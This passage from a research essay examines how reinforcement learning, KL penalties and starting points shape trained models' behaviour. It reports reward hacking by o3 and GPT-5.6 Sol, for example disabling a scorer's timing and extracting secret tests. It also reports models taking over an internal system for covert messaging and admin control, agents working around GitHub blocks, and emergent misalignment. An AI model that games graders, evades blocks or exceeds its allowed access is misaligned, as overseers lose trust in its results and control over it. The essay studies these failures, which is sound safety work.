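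Suppose one in a million answers from the reference policy exploits a bug in the grader, and the exploit gets a reward 1 higher than every other answer. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the odds of the exploit rise from one in a million to about 0.022, and the optimal policy uses it in about 2.2% of answers. At β = 0.05, an equally common setting, the factor is about 485 million, and the optimal policy uses the exploit in 99.8% of answers.

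A policy that always used the exploit would have a divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that divergence is 1.38, which is more than the reward from the exploit. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, which is less. The changeover comes at β ≈ 0.072, where the optimal policy uses the exploit half the time.

The penalty also affects the count in the power-seeking theorems, because the reference policy doesn't treat all outcomes alike. Suppose the reference policy in the waiting game takes the candy 99% of the time and reaches the chocolate and the hug 0.5% of the time each. One ending is worth 1 and the others 0. At β = 0.1, the penalised optimum favours waiting in two of the three possible reward assignments, as the theorems imply. At β = 0.5, it favours the candy in all three. Similarly, if a developer starts from a model that nearly always accepts shutdown, the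 penalty could preserve that behaviour, but only if it is large enough relative to the rewards.

Some developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models that reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such recipes, several others did the same, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still reported large gains. Skywork-OR1's developers tested both options and found that the penalty held the model so close to the reference that its score on a mathematics competition levelled off.

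*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model, so that the penalty doesn't dominate the updates. This changes the optimum. If every round reached its own optimum, n rounds at a given β would end at the same policy as one round at β/n. The one-in-a-million exploit would then appear in 2.2% of answers after one round at β = 0.1 and in 99.8% after two. The value of β alone therefore doesn't determine how far such a run may depart from the original model.

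The penalty also doesn't correct a bad reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable automatic checker. If the checker's errors are bad enough, training without a penalty ends with the model always giving bad answers. Any positive β prevents total collapse, but the share of bad answers can approach 100% as β shrinks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return pushes the model to settle on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing its source.

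### What reward hacking shows about optimisation

Reward hacking is the best-known evidence that training can get past the behaviour its designers had in mind and find something that scores higher.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that measures what advanced models can do, describes many cases involving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and disabled a function the scorer needed to time it properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, METR tested different instructions with 20 runs each. According to the results reprinted in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt,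 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

None of these runs gave o3 any reward. As METR notes, its evaluations are only evidence of what o3 learned in training, presumably on similar tasks. On a programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist, which fits that explanation especially well. An optimal policy for the task would gain nothing from such code, but a policy that had earned reward by finding answer files elsewhere might well write it.

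The rates of hacking also varied too much to support a simple claim that o3 always takes the highest-scoring route. METR found hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made a hack easier to find or merely suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

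By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unreliable. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

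| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. If "optimal" means the best score the software will give, Sol did far better than by the standard METR intended. But Sol's cheating rate may also depend on METR's prompts and the wording of its tasks, so we can't infer from it how near Sol's training came to the maximum reward.

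Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning helps show what it contributes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of openly available models in eight settings. In one setting, a model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The information available to the model shows that the grader checks only for an answer in the right format, so the model can score well by making one up. In another setting, the model can reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale.

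In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the grader more often, by a relative 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the heavy use of coding tasks in training. Some of the rise may come from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues didn't track the rate during training.

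Rogero cites evidence from training. OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on information about what users want and what the grader rewards, then tested what it did when the two conflicted. As training went on, it increasingly did what the grader rewarded. In another case, a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona happened to score answers higher if they mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained with it mentioned such creatures more often, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

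The goblin case shows that training can strengthen a habit with little planning. Some answers already mentioned creatures and scored slightly better, so the updates made such mentions more common. This is strong evidence for the local-gradient reading, but it also fits the optimal-policy reading, since more goblins meant more reward. To tell the readings apart, we need cases where a better-scoring behaviour exists but the model rarely or never produces it.

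### The limits of exploration

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for the penalised objective can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10^12 attempts remains rarer than one in 45 million, even if it earns the maximum reward. Removing the penalty or resetting the reference lifts this limit, but training still has to sample the answer. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses the one-in-a-million exploit almost every time, but a run that samples 100,000 answers to that prompt from the reference policy has less than a 10% chance of producing it.

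Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already do. Scores on a single attempt can't settle this. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. Given 256 attempts, the original model would have had more than a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training has therefore made a rare success common, as we would expect if updates can only strengthen what the model samples. If the original model never succeeded in any feasible number of attempts, a rise to 60% would show that training had built up the solution through intermediate steps.

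A model's answers tend to become less varied during training, which leaves fewer new ones to reinforce. *Scaling Up RL* reports that a KL penalty is a more stable remedy than adjusting how randomly the model samples its answers, and that resetting the penalty's reference model lets training keep improving the model over long runs. The Skywork-OR1 team saw a plateau with a fixed reference, so their result is evidence only about that way of training. A longer run, or one with a different reference, might have got past the plateau.

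Whether training finds an exploit also depends on the current model's skill. As with the StarCraft glitch, an agent that is more likely to get each step right can sometimes complete a sequence that a less skilled agent almost never would. So a language model that has read a great deal of code may easily find an exploit that an early game-playing agent could not.

Recent cases suggest that this has already happened. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They used it at first to pass messages, and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. When the developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, blocked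 certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

An old argument against the optimal-policy reading, that training would never stumble on complicated exploits, is much weaker for a model that can work them out. It still applies to behaviour that the model has no reason to try, or that is rewarded only after a long series of steps that each reduce reward.

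### Whether training corrects costly behaviour

Defenders of reasoning from loss often claim only that gradient descent, given enough time, will correct behaviour that loses a lot of reward, not that training reaches the optimum. A forecaster should therefore worry mainly about bad behaviour that wouldn't score badly in training, failures of optimisation, and behaviour that could do serious damage before training corrects it.

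How long training takes to correct a behaviour depends on how often the relevant situation arises. Suppose an agent initially makes a mistake 99% of the time in a certain situation, and each mistake lowers its reward by 1. With one logistic parameter, exact gradients and a step size of 1, training reduces the error rate to 1% in a little over 200 updates if the situation arises in every episode. If it arises in one episode in a thousand, training needs over 200,000 updates. If it never arises, training doesn't directly correct the mistake.

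Critics reply that even training to convergence is poorly described as minimising loss. One of their examples is *distillation*, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger one. The small network can reach a substantially lower loss this way than by training directly on the data from a random start until it stops improving, so ordinary training doesn't find the best parameter settings available. Developers also often stop training while the loss is still falling, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

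These examples refute the claim that trained networks reach the lowest attainable loss, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that training removes mistakes that greatly increase the loss. A language model whose training stops early may be slightly worse than it could have been at predicting thousands of rare words, but it won't still make a mistake that ruins every second sentence. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that gets somewhat less reward, and the disagreement is largely about how much slack there is. A strategy that would raise the average reward by 0.1% may never appear, even if a person can describe it in one sentence and prove that it scores better.

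Another defence relies on a level of performance instead of an optimum. Developers will keep working on a system until it is good enough to sell or to do research, so we can assume that it performs at that level and ask which ways of doing so are easiest for training to find. This avoids the objection from distillation, since the network no longer has to be the best possible. Critics still doubt that anyone knows how gradient descent trades loss against ease of discovery, and they are right that assuming a level of performance doesn't tell us. The assumption only rules out systems that can't do the work. An honest assistant, a reward-seeker and a schemer may all be able to do it, so predicting which one training will produce requires knowing something about how training gets to each.

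## Whether the starting point decides which solution training finds

The loss-minima and local-gradient readings lead to different predictions about which of several equal-loss solutions training will find. If the outcome depends mostly on the set of minima, training should usually end in whichever kind of solution takes up most of the low-loss parameter space, wherever it begins. If the outcome depends more on the path, the initialisation and the order of the updates should determine the solution, as the starting weights did in the two-weight regression. Researchers have tested this by training many networks to fit the same data and comparing their behaviour on other inputs.

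### Training compared with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with a procedure that follows no path through parameter space. It draws parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training data, so a solution's probability is its share of the parameter volume that fits the data.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times, each time starting from new random parameters and stopping once it made no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. Repeatedly drawing random parameters until they fit all 10,000 images is impractical, so they approximated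 that procedure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions they shared accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each total. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Other optimisers, kinds of network and small data sets gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture, not SGD, is the main source of its inductive bias.

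This is good evidence that volume predicts the average result of many runs. It is weaker evidence on whether the starting point matters, because every run began from a fresh random draw. As with the waiting game's second starting state, such runs can match random sampling on average even if each starting point determines where its run ends. The test images were also of the same kind as the training images, and both methods labelled over 98% of them correctly. The agreement is therefore mostly about which few difficult images a network gets wrong, and it doesn't show whether the methods would agree in situations unlike training.

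*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports training real networks without gradients. One method, *guess and check*, draws parameters at random until some fit the data. Test accuracy was comparable to SGD's with few training examples, which is where such methods are practical. A classifier that labels images by coin flips gets 20 two-way labels right about once in a million attempts and 40 right about once in 10^12. Random networks do better than coin flips on structured data, but the number of draws needed still rises steeply with the number of examples.

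Later work disputed the result. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the experiments and found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent. Widening the network helped gradient descent but not guess and check.

Alexander and colleagues then proved that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements by multiplying several adjustable matrices. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. For a class of activation functions that includes the linear one, they proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In the linear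 case, the entries of a very wide random product behave almost like independent draws, so fitting the measured quantities gives almost no information about the rest.

Greater depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. A product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one, so randomly drawn weights already favour simple tables. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth they tried. It started from small random weights, the standard choice for this problem, so its success also depended on a particular kind of starting point.

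Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result for networks with ReLU units. They draw parameters uniformly from all those, within fixed bounds, that fit the data to a given precision. If a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D has, with high probability, an error rate of at most roughly

wdWD / n

after n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of ways, and these copies take up far more volume than the fitting networks that generalise badly. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has over nine million parameters.

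The bound is consistent with the failure of wide networks in matrix factorisation, because it grows with W and eventually becomes useless if n stays fixed. Together, these results show that volume alone can explain good generalisation in some networks but not all. Neither theorem covers inputs unlike the training data. Madhow and Wang, for instance, measure error on new examples from the same distribution.

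### Networks that fit equally well and behave differently

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that a badly chosen starting point can lead ordinary SGD to a poor solution. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network until it had memorised the labels. They then trained the same network on the original images with the correct labels.

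For ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 data set, every version in this table reached essentially 100% training accuracy. The figures are average test accuracies over five runs:

| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly altered images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
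| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered images and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD changed the memorising network only slightly, moving its parameters by about 0.21 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Once the network fitted the correct labels, the loss did not require training to undo the rest of what the network had learned from the random labels.

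The other rows show how much this depends on the training method. A weight penalty and altered images change what training minimises, so they can give the bad solution a higher loss. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, leaves the loss function unchanged, yet it almost removed the gap by itself, so the path training took must have made the difference. The experiment shows that a starting point can decide the outcome, but not that it usually does, because the start was deliberately damaging and the combinations of techniques that practitioners normally use nearly erased the damage.

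McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, changed much less. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained parameters and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small new output layer.

On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to expose reliance on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

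This rules out the claim that nearly all solutions with good accuracy treat such sentences alike. It doesn't rule out the volume account, because 100 random samples would also vary if the volume were split between several kinds of solution. The experiment also doesn't show that the pretrained starting point settles the outcome, since all the models shared it. The models were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories, so pretraining and the data together seem to have settled some behaviours and left others to chance.

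The runs also differ in where they end up in parameter space. Two trained networks have *mode connectivity* if a path between their parameters never passes through much higher loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by mode connectivity in 2022, and that the groups essentially matched how the models handled sentences with shared words. The models that relied on shared words lay in a different basin of the loss from those that used grammar. Small differences early in fine-tuning may therefore have lasting effects, because an ordinary small update won't move a network across the region of higher loss between basins.

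Some differences between runs are measurement noise rather than signs of different solutions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. After correcting for sampling noise from the finite test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the smaller model's variation was noise. Such noise could not explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it matters for the much smaller differences that researchers often report in language models' misbehaviour.

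### Learning from one's own answers

McCoy and colleagues trained on examples that people had labelled. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model usually learns from answers it has sampled itself (*on-policy* training), so the starting model also influences the result by generating training data.

*RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting than other fine-tuning. The title refers to the idea that, among the solutions to a new task, this kind of training tends to find those close to the starting model.

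A small calculation shows how such a preference could arise. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer in style A 30% of the time, a correct answer in style B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so any mixture of correct answers in A and B earns full reward. If we measure distance by the KL divergence, as in the penalty for departing from a reference model, the full-reward policy closest to the starting model keeps A and B in their original ratio, at 75% and 25%. Its divergence from the starting model is −log 0.4, or about 0.92.

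Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations in style B would end near 100% B, with a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30. Policy-gradient training uses no demonstrations. If each answer has its own score, the initial slopes are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B, so A's score rises three times as fast at first. With exact gradients and very small steps, e^(−a) − e^(−b) stays constant, where a and b are the two scores. B's score therefore levels off while A's keeps growing, and the policy approaches 100% A, with a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.20.

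Without any penalty, on-policy training ends closer to the starting model than training on the B demonstrations does. But it doesn't end at the closest solution, because it exaggerates the model's existing preference. It ends closer because of the source of its data, not because it uses reinforcement learning, since supervised training on demonstrations in style A would reach the same endpoint.

All of these final policies have the same return, so the starting model's preference for A helps more in predicting the result here than the set of optimal policies does. However, a final policy that stays close to the starting model on the training task may still differ from it elsewhere, because updates to shared parameters can also change behavior outside that task.

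### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

*Emergent misalignment* is an extreme example of such a side effect. Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. The fine-tuning data contained only code, and lowering the training loss did not require these changes.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect of reward hacking. In that study, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues could greatly reduce this wider misbehaviour by *inoculation prompting*,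 which here means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed.

This matters to the dispute because the rewarded behaviour is much the same under both framings. A claim that training selects for reward hacking would be correct in both cases, but we couldn't tell from it whether the resulting model also misbehaves when there is no reward for cheating.

What the network learned about people and assistants in pretraining could explain the difference. Suppose it in effect assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant cheats half the time, with or without permission, while a well-meaning one cheats half the time with permission and 0.1% of the time without it. By Bayes' rule, one unpermitted cheat raises the probability of malice to about 83%, while one permitted cheat leaves it at 1%. These numbers are invented to illustrate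 how permission can change what cheating implies about the assistant.

A defender of the loss-minima reading can accept this account by treating the pretrained model as the Bayesian prior. But this prior is very different from the random initial parameters that Mingard and colleagues studied. It weights solutions by what the network learned in pretraining, so the starting point now helps determine which minima count as likely.

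### Inoculation as a test of the starting point

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) studied the method in simpler settings. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on correct answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still often wrote in capitals, but it answered in English once the instruction was removed. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but did not use all capitals.

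They explain the result by how surprising the examples are. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training has little left to change. An example with two numbers illustrates this. Let s be the model's general tendency to use Spanish and c the effect of the instruction. The probability of Spanish is the logistic function of s without the instruction and of s + c with it. Initially s = −4, so without the instruction the model uses Spanish 1.8% of the time. Training continues until the model uses Spanish in 99% of the training contexts. When the instruction is present, each update changes s and c equally.

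| Training condition | Initial c | Spanish without the instruction after training |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | – | 99% |
| An instruction the model doesn't connect with Spanish | 0 | 57% |
| An instruction the model understands | 6 | 6% |

In the last two rows, the training examples and the final loss are the same. Only the starting value of c differs, and it determines whether the trained model usually or rarely speaks Spanish. As in the two-weight regression, only the sum affects the loss, so knowing the set of minima isn't enough to predict which of these models training will produce.

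Tan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a real network, the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it to answer in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation after this training but not before it. The instructions were worded the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the change in the network. This is some of the most direct evidence that earlier training can determine how later training generalises, although the habits were harmless and the initial training was artificial.

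In the two-number model, even a meaningless instruction has some protective effect, but irrelevant instructions did not protect Tan and colleagues' models from emergent misalignment. In real networks, most of the change apparently occurs in tendencies that apply with or without such an instruction.

An instruction also protects only the examples it accompanies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested the effect of leaving out the instruction on examples of the unwanted trait that developers overlook. More of the trait appeared in ordinary behaviour at every error rate tested, and at the highest rate this happened in all six set-ups. Mistakenly adding the instruction to clean examples had comparatively little effect. In the two-number model, an example of the trait without the instruction raises s directly.

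### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The two-number model also predicts that Spanish will return in 99% of answers if the instruction is restored. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with more worrying habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers consistent with Hitler's biography, each in a distinctive format, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies to questions that used that format. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of the ten models almost never did so later, as long as they were given no such instruction. Restoring the instruction brought the rate to nearly 100%.

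Other instructions had unpredictable effects. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some of the nine models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. As with McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, models from different training runs behaved similarly in the usual test but very differently in a new one. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

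In a separate test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After the longest second stage, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it was told to format its answers as code, the rate rose to 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model never trained on insecure code. Later training had removed most of the original effect, but the order of training still made a small, measurable difference.

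They also tested whether on-policy training helps. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to, using either its own examples or another model's. When given the same instruction later, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own examples and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Training on its own examples also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. In a further test of those two models, misalignment under the instruction rose as the training answers became less probable for the model being trained. This fits the idea that less surprising data causes less unwanted change, though these experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

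The problem persists when this training happens earlier in a model's development. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue in a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought misbehaviour back, to a degree that varied widely between random seeds.

Researchers may be able to predict some of this from the network's internal activity. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared that activity under different instructions, just before the model responds. Instructions that put the network in a state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt brought the suppressed behaviour back more strongly. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone. In the waiting game, the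 constant k set how far training in one starting state changed behaviour in another. Similarity between internal states may let forecasters estimate something like k before they observe the behaviour.

Developers can also include the cue in training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes an inoculated model, restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to give the answers it would give without that prompt. The loss then depends on behaviour under the prompt, so its minima exclude the unwanted response and the result depends less on where training began.

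### A partial replication

The evidence about reward hacking is less settled than the evidence about Spanish and capitals. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with four openly available models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They built coding tasks with known loopholes. They either described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them, or first trained the model on invented documents about them.

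Reinforcement learning produced reward hacking in most of the runs where the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in random seed both learned to cheat, but one misbehaved in 65% of cases on the Frame Colleague test and the other in 39%. The overall rise in misbehaviour for this model was hard to interpret, because a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed had also become slightly more misaligned.

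Even before any reinforcement learning, training on the documents raised the misalignment score for the larger model in each family, but not for the smaller one. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. A developer who tested only the final model might wrongly attribute all its misbehaviour to the rewards.

Golechha and colleagues also tried six framings of the coding task, ranging from asking the model to cheat to asking it not to, with one run for each. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when asked to. On two of the tests, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts, the reverse of what Anthropic had found. But the rates were low, and a reply in the online discussion of the results accepted that the wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. The open models, the training method and the penalty for departing from the original model may all have contributed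 to the difference from Anthropic's results. The replication supports the claim that similar cheating can accompany different dispositions, but it doesn't confirm that changing the framing reliably controls which disposition results.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Liu and colleagues matched their networks on training accuracy, and McCoy and colleagues compared theirs on held-out examples, so the networks in either study could still have differed in training loss. A small difference in loss might explain part of a large difference in behaviour. Inoculation experiments that add or remove a prompt also change the training inputs, so they don't isolate the starting point. None of these experiments on networks or language models was designed to measure how trained systems treat their future options.

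A better test would start with several versions of one open model. Before reinforcement learning, researchers might train one version on stories in which assistants keep access and computing time, and another on stories in which assistants give these back when a task ends. They would check that the versions have similar skills, then train each on the same coding tasks with the same rewards, using many random seeds and several task orders. None of these tasks would offer spare permissions or involve a threat of shutdown.

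The researchers would compare only checkpoints with equal loss. In reinforcement learning each policy generates its own episodes, so they would evaluate every checkpoint on a common set of tasks. They would also match the return on each kind of task as well as the total, because two models can get the same average return by succeeding at different things. They would then test the models in new situations where a model could acquire permissions it doesn't need, keep a backup of itself or accept an early shutdown. They would measure the same behaviour before reinforcement learning to see how much of any difference the stories had created and how far reinforcement learning had preserved or enlarged it.

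If the set of minima mostly determines the final behaviour, the groups should become more alike with further training at the same loss, and their final behaviour should depend little on which stories they read. If the path matters more, the difference between groups should persist or grow. A wide spread within each group but no difference between groups would suggest that chance events during the run matter more than the pretrained starting point. For networks small enough to sample at random, the researchers could add a guess-and-check group to show how often each solution would appear if only its volume in parameter space mattered.

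The number of runs needed would depend on how much results vary between seeds. Suppose the rate at which trained models keep unneeded permissions has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs from the same start. With two runs per start, the standard error of the difference between two starts' average rates is also 10 points, so a true difference of 10 points would be easy to miss. With 20 runs per start, it falls to about 3 points.
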